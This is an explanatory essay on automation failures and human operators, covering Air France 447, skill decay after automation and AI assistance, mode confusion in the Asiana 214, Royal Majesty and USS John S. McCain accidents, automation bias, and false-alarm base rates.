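A pilot took back control of Air France flight 447 almost instantly. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and fell into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people on board. France's civil aviation investigators, the BEA, reconstructed its last minutes from flight recorders that lay on the seabed for nearly two years. This account follows the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) and gives times in UTC.

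Shortly after two in the morning the captain went to rest, as planned, and left two copilots in charge. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The copilot in the left-hand seat, who was monitoring, was 37 and had 4,479 hours on it. The aircraft was on autopilot at 35,000 feet, in cloud and light turbulence.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust followed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes that an aircraft uses to measure its airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The fault also changed the aircraft's control law, which is the set of rules by which software turns movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law an A330 will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully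 back. In alternate law, which now applied, that protection was gone and the pilots had only a warning. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and lose lift. The cure is to lower the nose.)

The copilot on the right said "I have the controls" quickly enough to have scored very well in a takeover-time experiment. The aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right within two seconds, and he responded with large side-to-side movements of the stick. He also pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. He had enough time at this point, because in alternate law the A330 more or less holds level flight if the pilot leaves the nose alone. The BEA thought the situation called for moderate inputs, mostly to keep the wings level. The first problem was a lack of skill, as neither copilot had ever trained in flying by hand at high altitude,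 where such large inputs are far too strong. The BEA also blamed the shock of an alarm in a quiet cruise, which it considered a normal reaction in any crew.

At 2:10:16, eleven seconds into the emergency, the monitoring copilot correctly said, "we've lost the speeds". The procedure for this fault was to switch off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and engine power, which will keep the aircraft safe whatever the speed display shows. Neither man called for it. They were now partly aware of the situation, since they had noticed the fault but had not connected it to the procedure.

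The cockpit's design contributed a good deal to this failure. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed and had rejected them, but they displayed no message to explain this. The central display listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and of flight protections. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think that the danger was flying too fast. The monitoring copilot read these messages out in no clear order and learned little from them.

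Meanwhile the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed. The monitoring copilot noticed and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was correct again, at 223 knots. At 2:10:49 the roll was under control, the nose was just over 6 degrees up and the angle of attack was slightly under 5 degrees. The monitoring copilot probably thought that the flight path was under control too. He had gone back to looking for the fault and began calling the captain.

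The stall warning started at 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the takeover, and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The copilot who was flying set full thrust and raised the nose. The BEA suspected that he was recalling the stall procedure for take-off, which uses a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees. An aircraft has power to spare near the ground but not at this height. The plane rose to about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. About 15 seconds into the warning the three speed displays agreed again, so the original fault had cleared and the pilots were struggling with its consequences.

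Neither pilot ever mentioned the stall warning. They may not have taken it in, because another alarm had been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected. The copilot who was flying may also have mistaken the shaking of the stalled wings for a sign of excessive speed, as some of his training material suggested. And the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, had disappeared and come back in a setting that commanded a climb. By now both awareness and skill were failing. He misjudged what the aircraft was doing and fell back on a response meant for another phase of flight.

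The captain came back at about 2:11:42, and within seconds the stall warning stopped because the stall had become so severe. The sensors that measure angle of attack need a proper flow of air, so Airbus had designed the system to discard their readings when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, mainly to prevent false alarms. Without those readings, the warning could not sound. At that point the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

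Half a minute later the copilot who was flying did lower the nose, which was the correct action. The measured speeds rose above 60 knots, the angle readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose up, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning again.

The captain had too little time. To understand the situation, he needed an account of the previous minute and a half from two colleagues who did not understand it themselves. The BEA thought it was probably already too late to recover the aircraft when he arrived. The aircraft hit the water at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

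The distance to the lorry fixes how long the driver has, whatever the driver does in the first second. On flight 447, the pilot's own actions in his first ten seconds on the stick cut the time he had from minutes to less than one minute. Iced probes generally clear within a minute or two, and an aircraft held level with its thrust restored would probably still have been flying safely when they did.

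### Other crews with iced probes

The BEA asked whether a different crew would have acted as the crew of flight 447 did, and compared reports from 17 similar events. Crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Some faced so many warnings that they could not choose a procedure, and others saw no need for this one. Many who heard a stall warning thought it inconsistent with the situation. Two of the failures on flight 447 were therefore common among airline pilots, and retraining the few who had shown them would not have solved the problem.

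Yet the other crews did not seriously depart from their flight paths. The clearest difference seems to be that the copilot on flight 447 kept the nose up. The BEA called his first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand but could not say why he persisted. The recorders captured his stick movements but very little about his intentions. The BEA listed several possible reasons, including that he was absorbed in levelling the wings, that he was half-consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted before the fault, and that he was overloaded.

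Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that probes could ice up, and Air France's first aircraft with replacement probes had been ready on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. But because a procedure existed and icing on other flights had not caused an accident, they considered the risk under control, and so did not notice that crews were not using the procedure. The safety case assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. The BEA pointed out that these two defences are not independent, since a crew that has lost control of the flight path cannot work out what is wrong.

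### Degree of automation and performance after a failure

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to test whether operators generally cope worse when a more highly automated system fails, which a single accident cannot establish. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it reached further along the sequence from gathering information to carrying out an action. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and compared that order with their order by people's performance. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1, when the two orders are exactly reversed, to +1, when they match.

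While the automation worked, performance tended to be better with more of it (average tau +0.51 over 16 experiments). Nine experiments also measured performance when the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand. Performance then tended to be worse the more automation people had been using (average tau −0.34). Situation awareness also tended to decline with more automation (−0.29), although four of the 11 experiments that measured it showed no effect and two showed the opposite.

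The harm seemed to be concentrated where automation went from analysing information to also selecting what to do. Six experiments compared these two kinds of system, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 for that measure rests on very little evidence. A plausible explanation is that people who still have to choose each action must keep track of the situation, so they already understand it when the automation fails.

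Ranks also do not show how large the losses were, so a tau of −0.34 could reflect half-second delays or crashes. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments, and experts took part in only three. Jamieson and Skraaning extend their doubts about levels of automation to these experiments, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can foresee. They would rather develop principles by observing real work. They seem right about the numbers, which nobody should apply to airline pilots when they come from students at a simulated control panel. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, since Bainbridge predicted it and the flight 447 pilots had the same trouble.

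Even if the effect is real, designers should not necessarily automate less. Suppose the extra automation brings a benefit *g* in each hour of normal running, breaks down with probability *p* in an hour, and makes each breakdown more harmful by *D*. It is worth having if *g* > *pD*. Autopilots probably meet this condition easily, because *p* is tiny and tired crews benefit on every long flight. The condition is harder to meet when *p* is moderate and *D* includes deaths, and it is difficult to apply when nobody has measured *p* or *D*.

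### Skills that last and skills that fade

In the six months before the accident, the copilot flying Air France 447 logged 368 hours and made 16 landings. His colleague logged 204 hours and made 9. Long-haul pilots can log many hours while flying very little by hand, so the two may have been out of practice at manual flying.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this suspicion in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, seven captains and nine first officers from U.S. airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, 623 of them in the previous year. The experimenters varied the amount of automation, from fully automatic flight to flying by hand on basic instruments with the flight director off. They also introduced instrument failures, graded the pilots' performance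 and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning held up well, even among those who seldom practised. The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike and tend to stay with people, whereas a cognitive skill "requires you to stop and think about the situation". Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks.

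Casner's result matches the diagnostic failure on flight 447 closely but the handling failure less well, since the copilot's first error was in handling the aircraft. One explanation is that he had never been taught manual handling at high altitude, so he had no such skill to lose. Another is that pilots being tested in a simulator expect something to happen, and he did not. An internal Air France safety review cited by the BEA also judged some long-haul pilots' flying skills to be poor, so Casner's finding that handling skills largely last may not hold at every airline.

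Casner and colleagues tested only 16 pilots, too few to estimate how common these problems are. They relied on the pilots' own reports of how much they practised. They also tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they had no record of how well the same pilots could diagnose a failed instrument ten years earlier. Some may never have been good at it, and mind-wandering could be either a cause or an effect of weak skills.

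In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software analyses the video from inside the bowel and marks possible polyps on the screen. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used it. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

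That share fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The most worrying interpretation is that a few months of using the software made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, although each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

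The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other explanations are possible. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The AI-assisted examinations give these objections some support. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without help before AI was introduced. If the software helps detection at all, something besides lost skill probably lowered the rate too.

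Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have searched less thoroughly because they had grown used to waiting for a marker on the screen. That would be a change of habit, closer to complacency than to lost ability, and presumably easier to reverse. The effect on patients is the same either way, but the hospital's remedy depends on the cause, which can't be determined from a detection rate alone.

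### Simulators and scheduled manual work

Practice is the usual answer to the loss of skill, and airlines already rely on it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots monitor the automation closely and occasionally switch it off to fly by hand. After flight 447, the BEA recommended that the European air safety regulator require regular exercises in handling an approaching stall and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude. The recommendation is well founded, since the copilots had practised neither at high altitude.

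All three pilots on flight 447 had already done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed, the flying copilot only four months earlier. The exercise set the fault at low altitude and showed conflicting speed readings, without the messages and alarms that occurred in the real cockpit. The pilots knew how to handle the fault as they had practised it but did not recognise it in flight. The BEA doubted that simulators could ever reproduce all the forms the fault can take. Simulators also do not easily surprise pilots, who arrive knowing that something will fail and often roughly what. These are problems with rehearsing a fixed script more than with simulators in general. Instructors could vary the symptoms, keep the timing secret and grade the diagnosis as well as the flying.

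Scheduled manual work tends to exercise the wrong skill. Pilots rarely, if ever, fly by hand at cruising height, so most of their manual flying comes around take-off and landing. This mainly trains hand control, which Casner and colleagues found to be durable anyway. To preserve the skills that fade, a pilot would have to switch off the map as well as the autopilot, or at least keep working out the aircraft's position and next step while the automation flies. That is tiring, and on nearly every flight it would not affect the outcome.

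In the Polish study, doctors still did almost half of the examinations (648 of 1,382) unassisted after the software arrived, a far larger share of manual work than any airline schedules. If the doctors did lose skill, that much practice failed to prevent it. But the study is not evidence for or against scheduled practice if they were merely overworked.

Practice also does not extend the time available to respond. In the motorway example, an expert driver who needs 3 seconds to understand the scene hits the lorry, as a novice would. When a failure leaves less time than a skilled operator needs, the automation has to bring the vehicle to a safe state on its own, as Bainbridge advised for faults that unfold within seconds.

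## Losing track of what the automation is doing

In some accidents, the automation stopped doing part of its job and experienced operators carried on for minutes or hours without realising it, often with a display in front of them. The pilots of Air France 447, by contrast, knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, because an alarm sounded.

A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to a given input. On the Airbus A320, pilots used the same control to enter either an angle or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. In January 1992 an A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountainside near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) cites the crash as an example and gives the French investigators' explanation that the pilots meant to descend at 3.3 degrees but instead commanded 3,300 feet a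 minute. At a typical approach speed, that is roughly four times as steep. The two settings looked almost identical on the display.

Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another. An automation surprise is an event in which the automation does something the operator did not expect. Mode confusion often leads to a surprise, but a broken sensor can also make the automation behave unexpectedly when the operator knows which mode it is in. An operator can also be confused for a long time without being surprised, as long as the actual mode happens to behave like the expected one.

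An operator can read the display and still not know what the automation is doing, because the display omits the system's state or gives it a name the operator doesn't understand. This differs from inattention, where looking at the display would have been enough. To tell the two apart, investigators can ask whether a careful person in the operator's seat, reading everything visible, would have known what the system was doing. If not, telling operators to pay more attention will not help.

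### Sarter and Woods in the cockpit

*Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* (1992), by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, examined how airline pilots used the flight management system, the computers that fly an aircraft along a planned route. Sarter and Woods surveyed pilots and observed crews learning to fly a more automated Boeing 737. Pilots became good at the standard tasks with experience, but some still had trouble following what the system was doing in less common situations.

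In a second study, published in 1994, Sarter and Woods had 20 experienced pilots fly a simulated 737 through a scenario designed to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge. The pilots handled routine tasks well. Most of their difficulties came in unusual or urgent situations, when they did not know which mode was active or did not understand how the modes affected one another.

*How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) offers an explanation for why operators lose track of an automated system's mode. Older machines changed mode only when somebody commanded it, but newer ones also change by themselves, for instance when an aircraft nears the altitude the pilot has set. A pilot therefore has to keep track of the mode even while giving no commands.

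In 2007 Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode labels, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. Both inattention and misunderstanding can therefore cause mode confusion. The study was small and its scenario was designed to cause trouble, so it cannot show how often mode confusion happens on ordinary flights. It does show that the problem is not limited to beginners, because the pilots were qualified professionals.

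### Two state machines

Asaf Degani, Michael Heymann and John Rushby showed how a computer can search for mode confusion. They describe the automation as a state machine, which is a list of states with a rule that gives the next state after each event. They describe the operator's idea of it as a second, usually simpler, state machine.

Suppose the automation is in state *s* and the operator's idea of it is in state *q*. Each event, such as a button press, updates *s* and *q*, each by its own rules. Mode confusion is any reachable pair (*s*, *q*) in which the two differ on something important, such as whether the software is controlling the speed. Three automation states and two operator states give only six pairs to check. A real autopilot has far more, so Rushby used a model checker, a program that explores every reachable pair and reports the sequence of events leading to each mismatch.

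In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), Rushby used a program to compare a description of the MD-88 airliner's autopilot with a description of how a pilot would expect it to behave. From these descriptions alone, the program found a problem that was already known. A pilot who adjusted the climb just as the autopilot began to level off could cancel the levelling-off, and the aircraft would climb through the altitude the pilot had set.

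The method depends on how accurately the second machine describes the operator's idea of the system. Rushby suggested basing this description on experts or training materials. If the two machines then disagree, a pilot who believed the manual would be wrong, which is useful to know before the aircraft enters service. But real pilots may understand the system less precisely than the manual describes it, or may have forgotten parts of the manual. Operators may also not know that a function exists, as with one piece of flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, and then their idea of the system has no state for it.

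### Asiana 214

The autothrottle of the Boeing 777, software that controls engine power by moving the thrust levers, is simple enough to check by hand. On 6 July 2013 the pilots of Asiana flight 214 were too high on a visual approach to San Francisco, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected flight level change, a mode in which the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose while the autothrottle supplies the power needed to reach a set altitude. The set altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb.

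The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control the speed. The table simplifies the sequence, and its last row adds a step the crew did not take.

| State before | Event | State after | Is software controlling the speed? | Pilot's apparent belief |
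|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Pilot selects flight level change | Flight level change | Yes | Yes |
| Flight level change | Pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers to idle | HOLD | No | Yes |
| HOLD | Pilots switch the flight directors, but never have both off together | HOLD | No | Yes |
| HOLD | Pilots turn both flight directors off together | Speed | Yes | Yes |

The danger arises when the autothrottle is in HOLD and the pilot believes it is controlling the speed. The pilot got into this situation while reacting to an automation surprise, the unwanted climb. He seems to have thought that the autothrottle would always keep the aircraft from flying too slowly as long as it was switched on, so his understanding of the system did not include a mode like HOLD.

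At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach. An autothrottle in speed mode would have added power at this point. The levers stayed at idle, the speed kept falling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when about 700 would have kept it on the correct path. The crew noticed the low speed and low path at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until below 100 feet, when it was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured.

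The cockpit displays showed the word HOLD and the falling speed, but not that the automation had stopped protecting the speed. A careful pilot could have read the label without knowing what it implied, although some 777 pilots knew of the problem and called it the "FLCH trap", according to AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014). But the three pilots watching the approach could have read the airspeed indicator without understanding HOLD. The NTSB attributed their poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on the automation. Mode confusion is probably why the pilot saw no need to add power, and nobody corrected him in time because of the poor monitoring.

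The easiest remedy was to switch off both flight directors (the guidance bars) together. This would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, which would have held 137 knots. The crew loosely followed a similar, informal Asiana practice. Such a procedure is unreliable, though, because a pilot who does not know about HOLD has no reason to care about the order in which the switches are moved.

Asiana wanted the software changed so that the autothrottle would maintain a safe speed even after entering HOLD. American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, KQED reported. But Boeing designed HOLD so that pilots could change power temporarily without disengaging the autothrottle, as they had to on older models, according to Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident. Boeing 777s had used automatic throttles for 18 years by then, the Los Angeles Times reported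 in *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014), so a change would also have affected many pilots used to the existing behaviour.

The NTSB called for a simpler design, better training and a new low-energy alert. The 777 already had a low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruising flight. The board wanted the new alert to work during approaches and to take account of height and the time engines need to build up power. The alert seems the best of the remedies, because it would work whatever mode the autothrottle was in and whatever the pilot believed about it. It would also need to be designed and certified only once, whereas training has to reach every new pilot.

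### Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its satellite positioning (GPS) antenna had separated at the connector. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the last known one using heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship slowly west. At 10:25 p.m. the next day, the ship ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from its intended track. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

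The receiver had signalled the change in four ways. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. It showed DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, which meant it had no valid satellite position. It marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, and it closed a switch that could set off an external alarm. None of this reached the officers at the central console. The receiver was in the chart room behind them, and the installer had not connected an external alarm.

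The autopilot's software did not check the invalid-data mark, because two companies had made different assumptions. Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected any connected device to check the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send a blank or unchanging position, and nobody had told the company that this receiver would switch to dead reckoning. The autopilot therefore treated the estimated position as a satellite position and steered by it, and the central display showed no change that the officers could notice.

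To catch bad positions, STN Atlas's autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if this differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. But both calculations now used the same heading and speed readings. However far the wind and sea moved the ship, both positions had about the same error, so the difference between them stayed near zero.

The ship also had an independent receiver for Loran-C, a positioning system that used radio stations on land. The autopilot could use either receiver but could not compare them. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, an average of half a mile an hour. Near Bermuda the officers expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile, so an alarm comparing them would have needed a higher threshold, say 2 miles. At the average rate of drift, it would have sounded after roughly four hours, more than a day before the grounding.

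The officers plotted the ship's position every hour that day, but they read the coordinates from the same small screen that showed DR and SOL. This copied the receiver's error onto the paper chart, so the chart agreed with the electronic map. Earlier GPS faults had usually made the map jump about and set off the loud alarm, so the officers seem to have treated a steady map and a silent alarm as proof that the position was accurate.

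Mode confusion explains the last few hours less well, because by the end a careful officer could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the receiver. At about 7 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The NTSB thought it was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west. The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never saw the next buoy but told the master he had. He took no action when lookouts reported high red lights to the side and, later, blue and white water ahead.

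Connecting a loud alarm to the existing switch would have been the cheapest remedy. Having the software check the mark would also have cost little, if STN Atlas had known it mattered. Training would have helped less with this failure because the officers already knew what DR and SOL meant, although they had learned the system on the job, with little practice at recognising faults. The NTSB thought a systematic analysis of how each component could fail would probably have revealed the problem, provided somebody analysed the whole installation. An analysis of the autopilot alone could easily have missed a receiver state that the autopilot's designers did not know about.

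After the accident, STN Atlas began updating its software to a newer data standard and took steps to exclude receivers capable of dead reckoning from its systems. The NTSB asked the standards bodies for an explicit way to mark dead-reckoned positions. It also asked for systems that compare independent receivers and for critical alarms that continue until someone silences them.

### USS John S. McCain

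The crew of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* lost track of which console was steering the ship. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) describes how, on 21 August 2017, the destroyer was overtaking the tanker in the Singapore Strait when its helmsman thought he had lost steering. The crew could transfer control of steering and engine thrust between consoles using touch screens. While moving thrust control to a second console, the lee helm, they had unintentionally moved steering there too, so the helmsman's wheel no longer controlled the rudder.

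The destroyer's steering was available throughout, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, and the crew responded to a fault that did not exist. Meanwhile, the port and starboard throttles were at different settings, so the engines pushed unevenly. Sailors in after steering, an emergency steering position at the stern, then briefly applied a large amount of left rudder. The uneven thrust and the rudder together turned the destroyer into the tanker's path. The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48.

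A ship's wheel looks the same when software has disconnected it from the steering. The bridge team did not take in whatever the screens showed about this, and did not know which console had the steering. The system was also in backup manual mode, which made the steering easier to lose because it removed a safeguard and let one console take control without the other agreeing to give it up.

The easiest remedy was to keep the safeguard on in normal operation, which needed no new equipment. The NTSB recommended permanent guidance telling destroyers with this bridge system to do this. Another easy improvement was to add instructions for transferring control between stations, which the existing written procedures lacked, according to the board's findings in PassageMaker. The board named as the probable cause the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. It also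 found that the touch-screen design had made the errors more likely.

In August 2019 the Navy announced a more expensive change: it would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting in summer 2020, Professional Mariner reported. Mechanical throttles should help with uneven thrust, because a sailor can see and feel when two levers are in different positions. The change would not necessarily prevent the steering error, since the helmsman already had a physical wheel. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* puts the damage from the collision at more than $223 million, which makes the expense easier to justify.

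*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on software in military accidents, traces such problems to the way armed forces buy software. Contractors typically fix the design early, and users are first consulted during final testing, when changes are expensive. The article cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage. That figure does not show how many accidents better decisions would have prevented. Even so, retraining a crew may look cheaper than redesigning a confusing console mainly because the Navy has already bought the console.

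### Does more feedback add clutter?

Each of these accidents suggests information that designers could have displayed more prominently, but a bridge or cockpit that displayed everything prominently would be unusable. The Royal Majesty's officers had often seen DR and SOL during brief signal faults, and may have learned to ignore them. In harbour, they also normally switched off the shallow-water alarm by setting it to zero, so that it would not sound continuously, and on this voyage it was still at zero at sea. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

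This is a good argument against adding indicators one at a time after each accident, but a weaker one against changing the indicators operators already use. The electronic map on the Royal Majesty could have shown the ship's estimated position as a circle that widened with time instead of an exact point, without taking up more of the console. Designers can also reduce the number of modes so that there is less to display, though pilots who liked the flexibility of HOLD might object.

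In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) propose that the controls themselves show what the automation is doing. A switch would move when software changed the setting, a button would stiffen or retract when pressing it was unsafe, and another would rise to suggest the next action. Sound engineers already use mixing desks whose sliders move by themselves to show the current setting. A helm wheel built this way might have stiffened or folded away when the *McCain*'s steering moved to another console.

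The idea is attractive, but Goedicke and colleagues have only early prototypes and have not yet shown that it works. Asiana 214 is a reason for caution, because all three pilots missed a physical sign that the autothrottle was not adding power. The thrust levers on a 777 already move when the autothrottle changes the power, and they were resting at idle.

### Systems without named modes

State-machine analysis requires somebody to list the system's states, which is harder when the system learned its behaviour from examples than when engineers wrote its rules. A learned system may show a single label, "on", while its abilities vary with the light, the road layout or the kind of obstacle ahead. Ordinary software can have unlabelled modes too. At highway speeds, Ford's cruise control in effect entered a different mode in which it ignored stationary vehicles, and the owner's manual did not mention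 this. But Ford's engineers had written that rule and could have displayed the mode, whereas the developers of a learned system may not know where its behaviour changes.

There is little direct evidence on whether learned systems make confusion more common. A learned system might need fewer buttons and named modes, and so have fewer modes that operators can misunderstand, like HOLD. Developers also usually use ordinary software to switch the system on and off and hand over control, and Rushby's method can still check that software. The harder problem is that an operator may know the system is on but not whether it can handle what is ahead. Displaying its internal states would not necessarily help. In Tempe, Uber's software reclassified Elaine Herzberg several times in under six seconds, too quickly for any operator to use a running list of the changes.

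Goedicke and colleagues argue that legible physical controls become more important as AI spreads, because AI hides decisions that people used to see. However, a switch can show only a state that somebody has defined. One of their examples comes closer to what a learned system would need. In a chemical plant, a cover over the emergency stop opens as conditions become unstable, which shows the operator that the automation is uncertain. This works only if the software can detect when it is near the limits of its competence and the operator believes the signal.

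## Deciding when to believe an automated warning or classification

Operators have to decide how much to trust a warning, a classification or the absence of a signal, and they can trust it too much or too little. The pilots of Air France 447 did not act on a correct stall warning, while the officers of the *Royal Majesty* took an alarm's silence to mean that all was well.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means making either of two errors despite available evidence to the contrary: following wrong automated advice (an error of commission) or failing to act because the automation gave no alert (an error of omission). The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer seems to have made an error of omission when he took no action on his lookouts' reports.

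People can show automation bias even without time pressure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those responsible had years to ask whether hundreds of postmasters had really turned to theft, but kept believing the software.

A complacent operator checks too rarely to see evidence beyond the automated system's output, while an operator with automation bias may see it but give it too little weight. The two problems need different remedies, because making people check more often doesn't help an operator who sees the evidence and still defers to the system.

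Automation bias is hard to tell from justified trust. Suppose software is right in 95 per cent of cases and a doctor in 80 per cent, their errors are unrelated, and only two answers are possible. When they disagree, the software is right about 83 per cent of the time. A doctor who always defers to the software will be wrong in about 17 per cent of disagreements, but will still do better than one who never defers. A single case in which someone followed bad advice therefore does not prove bias. An investigator has to show that the evidence available at the time should have outweighed the advice, or that the same people would have done better without it.

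Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field its usual terms for these errors in *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997). Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, including complacency and automation bias. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without proper regard for its effect on the operator's performance. Parasuraman and Riley thought that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad judgement about an alarm may stem from a decision by whoever set the alarm's threshold.

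### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Imagine a detector that catches 99 per cent of the events it is meant to catch and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the cases where there is no event. That sounds like a good detector. If the event is present in 1 case in 1,000, then 100,000 cases come out like this:

| | Event present | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
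| No alarm | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 2 per cent. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *p* (the share of cases in which the event is present), the chance that an alarm is real is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, false alarms outnumber real ones because ordinary cases are so much more common. Making the detector perfectly sensitive would hardly change this, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make about half the alarms real.

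An operator who ignores one of these alarms will be right 98 per cent of the time. Responding is still worthwhile when the loss from ignoring a real event would be more than about 51 times the loss from responding to an alarm. Stopping a production line for every alarm might not meet that test, but taking five seconds to look again nearly always does when somebody's life may be at stake.

Ignoring the alarms is dangerous because the detector is still very informative. An alarm raises the chance of an event from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 51, and silence lowers it to about 1 in 95,000. An operator who dismisses every alarm misses all 99 events that the detector caught. Experience won't correct the habit, since dozens of dismissals in a row may pass without harm. People also tend to carry the habit over from trivial alarms to serious ones, particularly when the two look or sound the same.

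Designers can set a high threshold, as Ford did for emergency braking, so that the detector sounds less often, but it will then usually miss more real events. They can also require a second detector to agree. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent, about 28 per cent of the joint alarms are real, but the pair misses 2 events in 100 instead of 1. Independent errors are hard to achieve, and the *Royal Majesty*'s two position estimates did not have them.

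The base rate also depends on how an organisation uses the detector. Hospitals can use AI to sort scans by how suspicious they look before a radiologist reads them, so some reading lists contain far more cancers than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists then unconsciously shift their threshold for calling a scan abnormal.

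### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied on software alone for some safety checks that earlier models had also built into the hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses.

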